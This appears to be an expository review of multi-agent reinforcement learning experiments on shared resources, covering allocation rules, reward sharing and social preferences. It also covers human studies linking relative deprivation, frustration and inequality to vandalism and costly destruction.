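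In Externality Mushrooms, a game from *Melting Pot 2.0*, a red mushroom gives one point to whoever eats it, a green one also rewards other agents, and a blue one rewards everyone except the eater. Eating an orange mushroom takes 0.1 points from the eater and destroys each red mushroom on the map with a probability of 0.25. The payoff rules are the same for every agent. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) reports that larger groups of agents trained in this game earned more, because eating mushrooms makes new ones grow, though the agents may have eaten too few blue mushrooms.

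Giving the agents different rewards for red mushrooms would turn this game into the missing experiment. Suppose two agents would share four red mushrooms equally, ignoring regrowth, and eating an orange mushroom destroys one of the four on average. If both agents earn one point per red mushroom, the agent that eats the orange one loses 0.6 points and its neighbour loses 0.5, so the eater is worse off however envious it is. If the eater earns 0.5 per red mushroom and its neighbour earns 1.5, they lose 0.35 and 0.75, and the eater is better off if its envy weight exceeds 0.875. A selfish agent is worse off at either rate, so if selfish learners on the lower rate kept eating orange mushrooms late in training, something other than the game's incentives would have to be the cause.

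## How rules for dividing the yield protect or exhaust the pool

In Harvest, agents take whatever they can reach. Many shared resources instead have a manager, such as a fisheries ministry that sets quotas, and the manager's rule can create or remove inequality. It seems natural to give everyone the same share, or to give the most to those who put the most back. In experiments, equal shares usually ruined the resource, while giving the most to those who put the most back often preserved it but shut some users out.

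### A pool that its users refill

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*, tested both rules on people. (Koster also led the study of berry preferences in Allelopathic Harvest.) Four players share a pool of 200 units, which the researchers presented as flowers in a field. In each round, a manager offers each player part of the pool. Players return as much of their offer as they like and keep the rest, which counts towards a cash bonus. Returned units grow by 40%:

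next pool = min(200, pool − total offered + 1.4 × total returned)

The pool can't grow beyond 200 units, and once empty it stays empty. If the manager offers the whole pool, the players can maintain its size by returning 1/1.4 of it, or 71%. From a full pool, this lets them keep 57 units per round, or nearly 2,300 over 40 rounds. If they keep everything in the first round, they get 200 units and nothing more.

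The simple rules all come from one formula. If R is the size of the pool and cᵢ is what player i returned in the previous round, the player's offer is

eᵢ = w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ

At w = 1, everyone gets an equal share. At w = 0, each player's share of the pool is proportional to what that player returned. Shares are always equal in the first round.

### One round under each rule

Suppose each player gets 50 units in the first round. Players A, B and C return 40 each, and D returns nothing. The 120 returned units grow to 168, which the manager then divides. The table continues this example into the third round, assuming that A, B and C keep returning 80% and D keeps returning nothing.

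| | Equal division | Proportional division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second offer to A, B and C | 42 each | 56 each |
| Second offer to D | 42 | 0 |
| Pool in the third round | 141 | 188 |
| Kept by A after two rounds | 18 | 21 |
| Kept by D after two rounds | 92 | 50 |

Under equal division, each unit a player returns grows to 1.4, but that player gets back only a quarter of that, 0.35. D therefore does far better than the others, and the pool shrinks by 16% per round. A, B and C would have to return 95% of their offers to keep it full. If two players returned nothing, the pool would shrink even if the other two returned everything.

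Under proportional division, the new pool is 1.4 times the total returned, and each of the four players gets a share of it equal to their share of the returns. Until the pool reaches its limit, each player therefore gets back what they returned plus 40%, and nobody benefits from what the others return. But a player with nothing to return gets nothing, so D, who gets nothing in the second round, gets nothing in any later round.

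A player can also drop out slowly. Suppose three players return 80% and the fourth returns 70%, almost enough to sustain the pool. The fourth player's offer shrinks by an eighth relative to the others' each round, and after 32 rounds it is below one unit. The game accepts only whole units, so that player can no longer return anything.

### What the groups did

Koster's team recruited 160 groups and assigned 40 to each of four managers: equal division, proportional division, an even mixture of the two (w = 0.5), and an allocator the team had trained with reinforcement learning. Each game could last up to 40 rounds, but the players didn't know the limit.

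| Rule | Pool lasted 40 rounds | Lasted with all four players | Gini coefficient of earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | Just under 0.4 |
| Learned allocator | 65% | About 36% | Just over 0.2 |

(The Gini coefficient is 1 minus the equality measure used in Harvest.)

Groups under equal division earned the least. Their offers were identical, so unequal offers can't have caused the collapse. But players who returned little earned more than those who returned a lot, and the screen showed everyone's running total. Some players may have stopped returning units because they resented this, and others because returning units didn't benefit them. The experiment can't separate the two motives. The low Gini coefficient mostly reflects that everybody earned little.

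Under proportional division, inequality accompanied a surviving pool. Among groups whose pool lasted, those that earned more also had more unequal earnings (a correlation of 0.69). The rule protects the pool by making each player bear the loss from not returning resources to it, and the inequality is largely a by-product of that. A player left alone with the pool has a strong reason to look after the stock, as did the agent in Harvest that held a territory.

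### A manager trained on imitation players

To train the allocator, Koster and colleagues first recorded 537 games that people played under various rules. They then trained neural networks to predict how much a person would return, given the current offers, everyone's returns in the last round, and the size of the pool. The allocator was trained with four of these virtual players to maximise the total they kept over 40 rounds, with no term for equality in its reward.

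Real groups playing under the allocator earned about 150% more than groups under proportional division, and their earnings were more equal. The gain came from how the allocator used the pool, which didn't last significantly longer.

The allocator cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It also divided the pool more equally when the pool was fuller. The example above suggests why this helps. Under proportional division, A, B and C have refilled the pool by the fourth round. They then return 160 of the 200 units, which would grow to 224 if the pool could hold them, so 24 units are wasted each round. If a manager readmits D at this point, that surplus offsets part of the loss when D returns nothing. Koster's team found that readmitting players when the pool was full brought the average return close to the ideal 71%.

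Among groups whose pool lasted under the allocator, those that earned more had less unequal earnings (a correlation of −0.5). Brief exclusion helped protect the pool, and lasting inequality was unnecessary.

The researchers also wrote a simple rule that imitates the allocator by setting w to (R/200)²². A player who has returned nothing gets 50 units from a full pool, 15 from a pool of 190, 4 from a pool of 180, and less than 0.1 from a pool of 150. In a second experiment, groups earned about as much under this rule as under the allocator, and their earnings were more equal. A retrained allocator later produced higher total earnings than the rule, but again with more inequality. Players preferred the rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand.

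Inexperience doesn't seem to explain why proportional division works poorly. In the last experiment, groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained allocator but fell under proportional division, even though the researchers had told players in the proportional division groups that keeping 29% would sustain the pool.

Unlike agents in Harvest, these players could not take freely from the pool, because the manager limited what each could have. A player could do the most harm by keeping the whole offer, which also earned that player money. The experiment therefore measures overuse, and it couldn't have shown whether players would give up money to damage the pool.

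### Pools on a network

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) found the same trade-off in simulations. Fifty individuals form a network, and each is at the centre of a local pool that it shares with its neighbours. Cooperators contribute to every pool they belong to, defectors contribute nothing, and the contributions grow by up to 50% before a rule divides each pool among its members. The individuals learn by imitation rather than by trial and error. Each one compares its latest payoff with a random neighbour's, and is likely to copy that neighbour's strategy if the neighbour did better.

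With equal division, cooperation and wealth fell almost to zero. With proportional division, about half of the population cooperated, and the Gini coefficient of wealth reached about 0.65. A planner trained by reinforcement learning raised cooperation to nearly 100% with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3, on networks where a few individuals have many neighbours.

In this model, inequality itself harms the resource, because an individual needs at least one unit for each of its pools to cooperate. Take a defector with four neighbours and 20 units. Under proportional division, it receives nothing and loses four units per step to upkeep, plus 5% of whatever it has above four. After four steps it has about two units, fewer than the five it needs, and it can never cooperate again, even if its neighbours are doing well by cooperating. This limits what its pools can yield, because a pool with five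 members can yield up to 250 units when all cooperate but only ten when one does. In the experiment with people, by contrast, a single remaining player could refill the whole pool, so excluding the others did the pool no such harm.

Some of the inequality under the planner comes from the network rather than from the rule. Even if everybody cooperates and every pool is divided equally, the Gini coefficient on the same kind of network is 0.28, because well-connected individuals draw on more pools.

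The agreement between the two learned managers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Oin and colleagues trained their planner with three hand-written teachers, one of which was based on Koster's rule. The planner reached high cooperation in seven of eight training runs when it imitated all three teachers early on, and in none of eight without any teacher. It became unstable on new networks over longer periods. The researchers extracted a simpler rule from it that takes into account how many neighbours each individual has, and this rule held up better.

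The rules in the two studies also favour equal division under different conditions. Koster's rule divides the pool equally only when it is nearly full. On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, Oin's extracted rule gives equal division a weight of 40% where people are poorest and usually less than 13% elsewhere. This difference is consistent with how the games work. In the network game, a little help at the right time keeps a poor person able to contribute, whereas in Koster's game, small offers from a depleted pool go to people who have just returned nothing.

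### Sharing the reward afterwards

A designer can also let agents harvest freely and divide the rewards afterwards. In *SocialJax*, enough sharing of this kind saved the apples. The researchers behind *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* measured how much is enough. Under the same scheme, if each of N agents keeps a share s of its own return, agent i ends up with

R′ᵢ = s · Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(N − 1) · Σⱼ Rⱼ

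where the sum runs over the other agents. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. At s = 1/N, all agents get the same, so what is good for the group is good for each of them.

In Harvest's plus-shaped patch, an agent that takes the last three apples keeps 3s of them, where s is the share of its reward it keeps. It also ends a stream worth ten apples, which seven agents would have shared equally. The agent loses 10/7, or 1.43, apples from this whatever the value of s, because it would have given away as much as it received. It therefore does better by leaving the apples if it keeps less than 48% of its reward (3s < 1.43).

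The researchers first trained selfish agents, adding them one at a time. Commons Harvest, the *Melting Pot* version of the game, went well with two to four agents and collapsed with five to seven, roughly as the arithmetic on sharing a patch predicts. The researchers then gradually lowered s while continuing to train the same agents, to see when they would stop acting selfishly.

| Game | Agents | Self-interest level | Weight on another's point, relative to one's own |
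| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.4 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | Not a social dilemma | – |

In Commons Harvest, the group's return rose from 295 when agents kept 33% to 540 when they kept 29%. This matches *SocialJax*, where the return on the open map jumped somewhere between weights of 0.25 and 0.5. The exact threshold is uncertain because each level had only five training runs, and returns at 33% varied widely.

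Sharing didn't help in Externality Mushrooms, because selfish agents already have a reason to cooperate there. A green mushroom gives two points split among all five agents, so the eater gets only 0.4, compared with one point for a red mushroom. But eating a green one makes more green ones grow, and the eater gains again when others eat those.

Reward sharing also makes incomes more equal, but it protects the apples by giving each agent a stake in what the others harvest, a stake that inequity aversion doesn't provide.

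These experiments all used equal reward per apple. With unequal reward, agents that earn more per apple should be harder to restrain through sharing, the opposite of what one would expect if low reward drove the damage. In the same patch, if an agent earns 0.5 points per apple and its six partners earn an average of one, it does better by leaving the last three apples as long as it keeps less than 65% of its reward. If it earns 1.5 points, the threshold falls to 38%, because its own apples are worth more to it while its partners' apples are worth the same. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction.

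### When shared reward lets agents idle

If agents share all reward, each gets its portion whether it works or not. Each also has trouble learning which of its actions matter, because most of its reward comes from what others do. Researchers call agents that stop contributing for these reasons "lazy agents."

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar when they varied the target angle in social value orientation. At 0°, the target is for the agent to get all the reward, and at 90° it is for the others to get it all. The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, with five playing together in each episode, on Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. In some populations every agent had the same target, while in others the targets varied around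 an average.

| Targets | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

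In HarvestPatch, the populations of pure altruists had the highest return and by far the lowest equality. Most agents left the reward to others, and a few collected nearly all of it. Too many pickers ruin the patches in this game, so agents that don't pick do no harm. The inequality was probably a result of the same restraint that produced the large harvest.

Cleanup is different because some agents have to do the cleaning. In that game, the varied populations with an average of 75° earned more than three times as much as the pure altruists and had the most equal returns. The same kind of preference can therefore produce a large, unequal harvest in one game and a poor one in another.

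In both games, the median agent earned more in varied populations than in uniform ones, and McKee and colleagues attribute this advantage to diversity. But the uniform populations had targets of 0°, 45° or 90°, while the varied populations did best with an average target of 75°. Some of the advantage may therefore come from having strong but incomplete concern for others. Comparing varied populations with each other is a better test of diversity. In HarvestPatch, wider variation raised the median return somewhat when the average target was high, but in Cleanup the researchers found no significant effect of this kind.

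The experiments on reward sharing suggest a partial remedy for idleness. When the researchers trained new groups in Commons Harvest and Clean Up, agents that kept a share of their own reward equal to the self-interest level did better than agents that pooled everything. They still had reason to protect the harvest, and they could more easily tell what their own actions earned.

An agent that collects nothing may still be doing useful work, though. In a recording of Clean Up after training with shared reward, one agent cleaned the river full-time and ate no apples. If each agent keeps 25% of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others, and the six other agents each eat 100 apples, the cleaner receives 75 points and each of the others 87.5. Without sharing, the cleaner would get nothing, and a selfish learner would soon stop cleaning. In this case, sharing reduces an inequality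 that would otherwise stop the work on which the apples depend.

### Paying agents for the state of the group

Designers can also penalise inequality between groups directly. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, did this in a version of Allelopathic Harvest where half the agents can move only every second turn. Their learning method subtracts a penalty based on how much the slow and fast agents differ in their average returns in the last episode and in their expected future returns. The penalty narrowed the gap between the two types without worsening inequality across the whole population, but it reduced efficiency.

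A loss of efficiency isn't surprising, because the penalty shrinks just as much when the fast agents earn less as when the slow ones earn more. The berries in this game don't run out for good, so the result doesn't show whether a narrower gap in reward would protect a resource that can be permanently depleted.

*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) entirely replaces the reward for apples in its version of Harvest with a learned reward. A program compares pairs of finished episodes and ranks them by a measure of how the group did, such as efficiency, sustainability, equality or peace. A neural network learns from these rankings to predict a reward for each step, so that steps typical of better episodes earn more. All agents learn from the same network's predictions, each using only what it can see.

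Suppose the agents in one episode eat the last apples in their patches early on, while those in another leave them and collect more in total. If the program ranks episodes by efficiency, the second ranks higher, and the network can learn, without a programmer specifying the rule, to give a low reward for eating an isolated apple. Caftory and colleagues report that their agents learned to hold back when apples were scarce and came closer to the chosen goals than agents trained on ordinary rewards. They tested the method in only one game and call it a proof of concept.

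The method lets a designer specify equality directly as a goal, but equality alone would be a poor goal because it doesn't measure the size of the harvest. Caftory's team also trained agents on combinations of goals, which can avoid this problem if one of the goals rewards keeping the apples alive. Because all the agents learned from the same reward function, the experiment shows how a designer can protect the apples but not whether unequal reward puts them at risk.

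## Frustration, relative deprivation and destruction in people

Some players in Koster and colleagues' pool game may have stopped returning units because they resented others who kept everything. People often explain riots and vandalism in the same way, saying that those who have less get angry and smash things. Social scientists have debated this explanation since the 1930s, and their theories differ on who destroys, what they attack and when.

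### Four explanations

John Dollard and four colleagues at Yale proposed the oldest of these theories in *Frustration and Aggression* (1939). They argued that frustration always leads to some form of aggression, and that all aggression results from frustration. By frustration they meant an obstacle stopping a person from getting something they were about to get, not the feeling that follows. The more the person wanted it, and the more completely the obstacle blocks it, the stronger the urge to attack. The urge is mainly to attack the obstacle, but if that is dangerous, the person may attack something safer. Nobody else has to be better off for this to happen, so a fisherman whose line snaps may kick his boat whether or not his neighbour has caught anything.

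The claim that frustration always leads to aggression was too strong, because people also respond to setbacks by trying harder or giving up. In 1989 Leonard Berkowitz revised the theory, proposing that a blocked goal makes people aggressive only to the extent that it makes them feel bad. A setback they expected therefore provokes them less than one that looks deliberate. Some papers still give the strong version. *The Influence of Perceived Crowdedness on Aggressive Behavior*, for instance, summarises the hypothesis as a claim that frustration inevitably produces aggression.

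Relative deprivation adds a comparison with others. During the Second World War, Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues found that American soldiers were least satisfied with their chances of promotion in the branches where promotion was most likely. One explanation is that a soldier there saw many comrades move up and felt passed over if he didn't. W. G. Runciman set out the conditions for this feeling in *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* (1966). *Relative Deprivation*, a paper on income inequality and risk-taking, lists them: the person lacks something, knows that others have it, wants it, and thinks getting it is realistic. Runciman also distinguished people who feel they personally have too little from people who feel their group does.

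Ted Gurr applied the idea to political violence in *Why Men Rebel* (1970). *The Psychological Roots of Societal Self-Harm* (Richardson, von Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) describes his version as a gap between what people think they ought to have and what they have. As the gap grows, so do frustration and resentment, and violence becomes more likely. The gap can widen even while everybody gets richer. If someone expects ten and gets eight, the gap is two. If they get nine the next year but were promised fourteen, the gap is five. *Social movements and collective behavior*, a review of research on protest, describes a related point that Alexis de Tocqueville made in the 19th century, that permanent misery produces despair, whereas people revolt when things get worse after a period of improvement.

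These theories explain why an individual might want to attack something, but people riot in groups. Henri Tajfel and John Turner's social identity theory draws on experiments in which strangers rewarded their own group and punished the other, even though researchers had assigned the groups by tossing a coin. According to the theory, people join in destruction when they identify with a group, see its problem as shared, and believe that acting together can change it. The group's norms then shape what its members attack. *The evolving normative dimensions of "riot"* (Stott, Ball and colleagues, 2018) uses interviews about the 2011 English riots to study how such norms change during a riot, and how those changes help it spread to new targets and places. According to Richardson and colleagues, most of the rioters shared a strong anti-police identity.

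Economists such as Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler have proposed that people fight civil wars where there is something to seize, where they lose little by fighting, and where they have the means to organise, whether or not they have a grievance. If so, greater inequality could even reduce violence, because the poorest can't afford to mount a rebellion.

| Explanation | Who destroys | What they target | When |
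| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frustration-aggression | Anyone whose goal something blocks | The obstacle, or a safer substitute | Soon after the setback |
| Relative deprivation | People who think they have less than they deserve | Those who are better off, or whoever they blame | When the gap widens, even in good times |
| Social identity | Members of a group with a common grievance | Whatever the group considers a fair target | When they expect others to join in |
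| Greed | Those with much to gain and little to lose | Whatever is worth taking, or whoever guards it | When the loot is rich or the guard is weak |

Greed can't explain an act in which a person gives something up and gains nothing, now or later. To test the other explanations, experimenters therefore give people a chance to do damage that brings them no gain.

### Two teams and two parks

Rioters often wreck their own surroundings, at the risk of injury and arrest. Richardson's team at University College London calls this "societal self-harm" and built a game, Parklife, to study the psychology behind it. Dezecache, Allen and colleagues (2021) reported the main results in the journal article *We predict a riot*. The Nuffield Foundation, the charity that funded the work, gives a total of 19 sessions and 171 participants in its announcement, *Social inequality leads to vandalism in experiments*.

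In a typical session, six to twelve people sit around a large screen that shows two parks, one for each team. Each player has a phone with two buttons. Tapping "do" fills a bar, and when it is full, the team's park gains a feature such as a bench or a flowerbed. Tapping "undo" fills another bar, and when that is full, a feature in the other team's park breaks. Players can also choose not to tap. The game lasts three minutes.

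In half of the games, both teams had to tap the same amount for each new feature. In the rest, one team had to tap twice as much, while vandalism took the same effort for both. Vandalism never improved a team's own park, and it used up time the player could have spent building. Neither team used the other's park, so a vandal destroyed a rival's property rather than a shared resource.

Players spent about a quarter of their taps on vandalism in equal games, and about a third when their team was disadvantaged. The researchers estimated a 99.7% probability that disadvantage raised vandalism. The corresponding probability for advantaged teams was 62.1%, not far from the 50% that would mean no evidence either way. Richardson and colleagues have since run many versions of the game with thousands of people, online and in person, and say that the main finding always recurs.

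However, most of the vandalism would happen without inequality. If a team would spend a quarter of its taps on vandalism when not disadvantaged and a third when disadvantaged, disadvantage accounts for about a quarter of the damage. Rivalry, boredom or curiosity about the button may account for the rest.

The Nuffield Foundation adds that disadvantaged teams built fewer features because they had diverted effort to vandalism. Simple arithmetic suggests that this was a minor reason. Suppose a team taps 600 times and spends a quarter of its taps on vandalism. If a feature takes ten taps, as in an equal game, the team builds 45 features. If a feature takes 20 taps, it builds 22.5. If vandalism also rises to a third of its taps, it builds 20. In this example, the extra taps needed per feature account for 22.5 of the 25 features lost.

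The same rule makes the vandalism harder to interpret. In an equal game, a team that wants to catch up can add a feature to its own park or break one in the other park, and if each takes ten taps, both narrow the gap equally fast. For the disadvantaged team, building takes 20 taps and breaking still takes ten, so vandalism closes the gap twice as fast as building. A player who felt no resentment but wanted the two parks to look equally good at the end would also vandalise more.

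The researchers changed the value of one act relative to another, rather than scaling all of the disadvantaged team's rewards by one half. A cleaner test would halve the effect of every tap the disadvantaged team makes, on either button. The team would still fall behind, but breaking things would be no better a way to catch up than in an equal game.

### What the players felt

After each game, the players answered a questionnaire. Compared with players in equal games, members of disadvantaged teams were less happy and members of advantaged teams were happier. The disadvantaged players also reported more frustration, anger and resentment than the advantaged ones. They thought their team deserved more park features and had suffered an unfair disadvantage. Relative deprivation requires this combination of feelings and beliefs, since disappointment alone would give players no reason to call the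 game unfair.

The advantaged players, by contrast, thought their team had performed well and was responsible for its nicer park, even when they knew the researchers had set up the game to favour them.

Players answered the questionnaire after the vandalism, so it can't show that resentment caused the vandalism. Losing for three minutes, and watching the other team smash benches for some of that time, may well have made players resentful. The researchers used simulations to trace the order of events.

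### Simulating the players

The researchers wrote simulated players that follow fixed rules and do not learn from reward. They adjusted the rules until the simulated teams behaved as much like the real ones as possible. Each simulated player can see how many features each park has and how many players on each team are building or vandalising. At every moment of a 180-second game, it builds or vandalises with some probability.

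In the version that fitted best, a player mostly attends to its own team. It is more likely to vandalise when many of its teammates are building, and more likely to build when many are vandalising. Occasionally it compares the two parks, and if its own is worse, it becomes frustrated and more likely to vandalise. In an unequal game, the difference between the parks keeps growing, so these comparisons have more effect over time.

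Richardson and colleagues compared this model with two simpler ones. In the frustration-only model, players react to the difference between the parks but ignore their teammates. In the asocial model, players ignore everyone else's behaviour and tap at constant rates, with a higher rate of vandalism for the disadvantaged team in unequal games. The asocial model represents the possibility that vandalism is just the easier way to close the gap.

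The full model beat both. The researchers describe the evidence against the frustration-only model as "strong" and against the asocial model as "positive", a weaker grade on the usual scale for such comparisons. The simulations are therefore least decisive about the cost of building, which is also where the experiment's own evidence is weakest. The asocial model also assumes a constant rate of vandalism. Real players who cared only about the gap might vandalise more as it widened, but nobody tested that version.

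*Relative deprivation and social identity in laboratory based riots*, an earlier conference paper by Allen, Dezecache and Richardson (2020), calls relative deprivation a "key and necessary mechanism" for the extra vandalism by disadvantaged teams. "Necessary" here means that the simulated teams don't reproduce the increase without it, though a simulation with different rules might.

None of the four theories predicts the teamwork in the full model. According to the Nuffield Foundation, players vandalised only when others on their team kept building, although players weren't allowed to talk. People who were just lashing out would have had no reason to check that somebody else was looking after the park. The frustration-aggression chain may explain why a player wants to break something, but not why they would wait for a suitable moment.

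### When teammates seem alike

In the basic version of Parklife, the teams were random groups of strangers. Later experiments varied how much the players thought they had in common. In one, players filled in a survey about their political views and saw answers that the researchers had made up but that the players believed came from each other. Players' politics correlated with how much they vandalised when they believed the researchers had formed the teams by political orientation, but not when the teams were random.

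Another experiment used an optical illusion, a spinning dancer that some people see turning clockwise and others counterclockwise. The researchers told players that the direction they saw might reveal something about their personality, then gave them false information about how many of their teammates saw the same rotation. The more teammates players believed saw the same rotation, the more strongly they responded to inequality. The researchers found this first in India and then in Britain.

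These results favour combining theories, with disadvantage supplying a motive and a common identity strengthening it. But group identity doesn't always matter. In an experiment where each person faced a single opponent, Kassab, Halbeisen and Walther (2025), in *The unfairness we feel*, told some players that their opponent studied a different subject or attended another university. This had no effect on how deprived they felt or how aggressive they were. Group identity may matter less when a player has no team to act with.

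### Unfairness or anger

Kassab and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to find out what happens between being worse off and doing damage. They had 184 students play a betting game for real money against an opponent that was actually a computer program. On each turn, a student chose a number from 1 to 10 and won either that many coins, worth five cents each, or none. Higher numbers had worse odds. The student and the opponent each placed 20 bets and saw each other's results.

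Half of the students had equal odds throughout. For the rest, the first half of the game was fair, but then their chances fell with every turn while the opponent's rose. These students finished an average of 76.5 coins (nearly €4) behind, while students in the fair version finished about level.

Each student could then blow up the opponent's coins by clicking four times on each one, but gained nothing by doing so. Students had 20 seconds, plus half a second for each coin by which the opponent was ahead. The researchers measured coins destroyed per second so that the extra time wouldn't count as extra aggression. Deprived students destroyed 0.25 coins per second, and the others destroyed 0.16.

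That is a difference of more than half, but individuals varied so much that being deprived explains only about 2% of the variation in destruction. It explains 58% of the variation in how unfair the students thought the game was. Rigging the game made nearly everybody feel cheated, and a few of them responded with destruction. The difference in destruction is only just statistically significant by the conventional test after adjusting for which of two datasets a student belonged to, and it is borderline without the adjustment.

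The researchers then divided the difference of 0.09 coins per second into separate routes. Deprived students scored 1.76 points higher on perceived unfairness after accounting for mood, and each point was associated with 0.09 more coins destroyed per second. Multiplying these gives 0.16 coins per second for the route through perceived unfairness. The researchers calculated the other routes the same way.

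| Route from deprivation to destruction | Coins per second |
| --- | --- |
| Through perceived unfairness | +0.16 |
| Through less pleasure, which raises perceived unfairness | +0.04 |
| Through more anger, which raises perceived unfairness | +0.02 |
| Through less pleasure alone | −0.02 |
| Through more anger alone | +0.02 |
| Left over (the direct effect) | −0.13 |

So perceived unfairness mediated the effect. Anger mattered only to the extent that angrier students also found the game more unfair, which fits relative deprivation better than a direct chain from frustration to anger to attack.

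The direct effect is negative, meaning that among students who felt equally cheated, those the game had actually cheated destroyed fewer coins per second. This may be a result of measuring destruction per second rather than evidence that deprivation made students gentler. A student who is 76 coins behind has 58 seconds to destroy coins, while a student who is level has 20. If people lose interest in clicking after a while, a longer period lowers their rate whatever they feel. In total, deprived students would have destroyed around 15 coins each, and the others around three.

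Kassab and colleagues warn against reading the routes as proven causes. They assigned deprivation at random, but they only measured the feelings, after the game. Students who like destroying things might also be quick to call things unfair. Models with the same variables in a different order are equally compatible with the data.

In earlier experiments by Tobias Greitemeyer and Christina Sagioglou, people who were told that their social status was lower than a comparison group's behaved more aggressively than people who believed that theirs was higher. For example, they stuck more needles into a doll to punish another person. In those experiments, hostile feelings did mediate the effect. Kassab and colleagues suggest that the repeated losses in their own game gave feelings time to sharpen the sense of unfairness, whereas a single piece of bad news does not. *The impact of personal relative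 deprivation on aggression over time* (Greitemeyer and Sagioglou, 2018), a later survey study, found that people who felt more deprived reported more aggression later on, even after controlling for their earlier aggression.

### Paying to destroy

Exploding a coin takes only a few clicks, but economists have also tested whether people will pay to do damage. In the "joy-of-destruction game", which Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh described in 2009, people can give up some of their own money to destroy more of somebody else's. In one version, 39.4% of participants did so.

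Berger, Diekmann and Wehrli (2024), in *Does Improved Upward Social Mobility Foster Frustration and Conflict?*, used this game with 2,114 Americans to test a theory about the puzzle that Stouffer had found. The theory comes from the sociologist Raymond Boudon. Everybody in a group can compete for a limited number of good positions or stay out. In the experiment, a winner received $2, a loser $0.55, and anyone who stayed out $1. If n people compete for k positions, with k smaller than n, a competitor can expect

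(k/n) × 2 + ((n − k)/n) × 0.55

dollars. With seven positions and all 20 members of a group competing, this comes to $1.06, so everyone should compete, and 13 people lose. With one position, only about three people should compete, and two of them lose. Better opportunities can therefore create more losers, and Boudon assumed that the losers are the ones who feel deprived, because they paid the same price of entry as the winners and got nothing for it.

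More participants competed than the theory predicted when there was one position, and fewer did when there were seven, so the share of losers fell steadily as opportunities improved.

| Positions for 20 people | Predicted losers | Actual losers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | 53% |
| 7 | 65% | 38% |
| 15 | 25% | 11% |

Afterwards, each participant could spend up to ten points, worth ten cents, to reduce another group member's payoff by five times the amount spent. Participants decided separately for each kind of target. The last three columns give the average number of points they spent.

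| Who paid | Share who paid to destroy | Against a winner | Against a loser | Against someone who stayed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Losers | 51.8% | 2.48 | 2.04 | 2.13 |
| Winners | 40.1% | 1.89 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| Those who stayed out | 22.2% | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Losers were the most destructive, as both relative deprivation and frustration-aggression theory predict. A random draw decided who won, so losers and winners should otherwise have been alike, although many people dropped out between the two parts of the experiment, which weakens this comparison somewhat. Comparing losers with people who stayed out is less informative, because those people chose to stay out and may have been less combative to begin with.

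The losers' choice of targets is harder to explain by relative deprivation, because they spent almost as much on hurting other losers as on hurting winners. Fehr and Schmidt's envy term can't account for this either. A loser who spends one point to take five from another loser starts level with the target, so has no disadvantage to reduce, and ends four points ahead. Only 0.44 of the 2.48 points that losers spent against winners, less than a fifth, depended on the target having won. Dollard's idea that frustrated people attack whatever target is available fits these results better.

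But frustration is also a poor explanation. Losers reported more frustration than anyone else, by about 2.7 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Yet across individuals, the correlation between reported frustration and money spent on destruction was only 0.1 in groups of six and 0.2 in groups of 20. Reported frustration therefore accounts for between 1% and 4% of the variation in that spending.

People's expectations of others were a better predictor. Participants who thought that their group members would destroy a lot also destroyed a lot. Once Berger and colleagues took these beliefs into account, the extra hostility of losers compared with those who stayed out shrank by about two-thirds in small groups and by more than half in large ones. Berger and colleagues suggest that winners may have been striking first against people they expected to attack them. Another possible explanation is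 that spiteful people assume everybody else is spiteful.

### Does the worse-off side do more harm?

An experiment that Richardson and colleagues review comes closer to unequal pay for the same act. Two groups of three people bought tickets for shares of a prize, and one group received four times as much of the prize per ticket as the other. Members of each group could then pay to destroy some of the other group's earnings. They gained no money by doing so, though it was cheaper when the whole group took part.

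The disadvantaged side burned significantly more than the advantaged side. But the researchers also ran groups in which every ticket earned the same, and those groups burned more than the unequal ones. They attribute this mainly to resignation among the disadvantaged, who were so far behind that they saw little point in fighting. Without the equal groups, the poorer side's attacks on the richer one would have suggested that unequal pay causes conflict. Demir and colleagues' data on tagging in Harvest could mislead in the same way, because they lack an equal-reward comparison for plain learners.

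Parklife did include equal games, and the disadvantaged team's vandalism went up compared with those games. Several differences between the studies could explain their conflicting results. In Parklife, building cost the disadvantaged team twice as much, whereas the disadvantaged ticket buyers earned a quarter as much. A Parklife player could also break something without waiting for teammates, and lost only time by doing so.

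In another money-burning experiment, Abbink, Masclet and van Veelen gave each person 50 tokens and the chance to pay to reduce the holdings of somebody who had between 50 and 600. People destroyed significantly more often when the other person also had 50 than at any higher amount. A wish to rank higher than the other person would explain this, since burning a few tokens puts a person ahead of an equal but not ahead of someone with 600. The winners in Berger and colleagues' experiment may have had a similar motive, since they were already ahead and still destroyed more than people who had stayed out.

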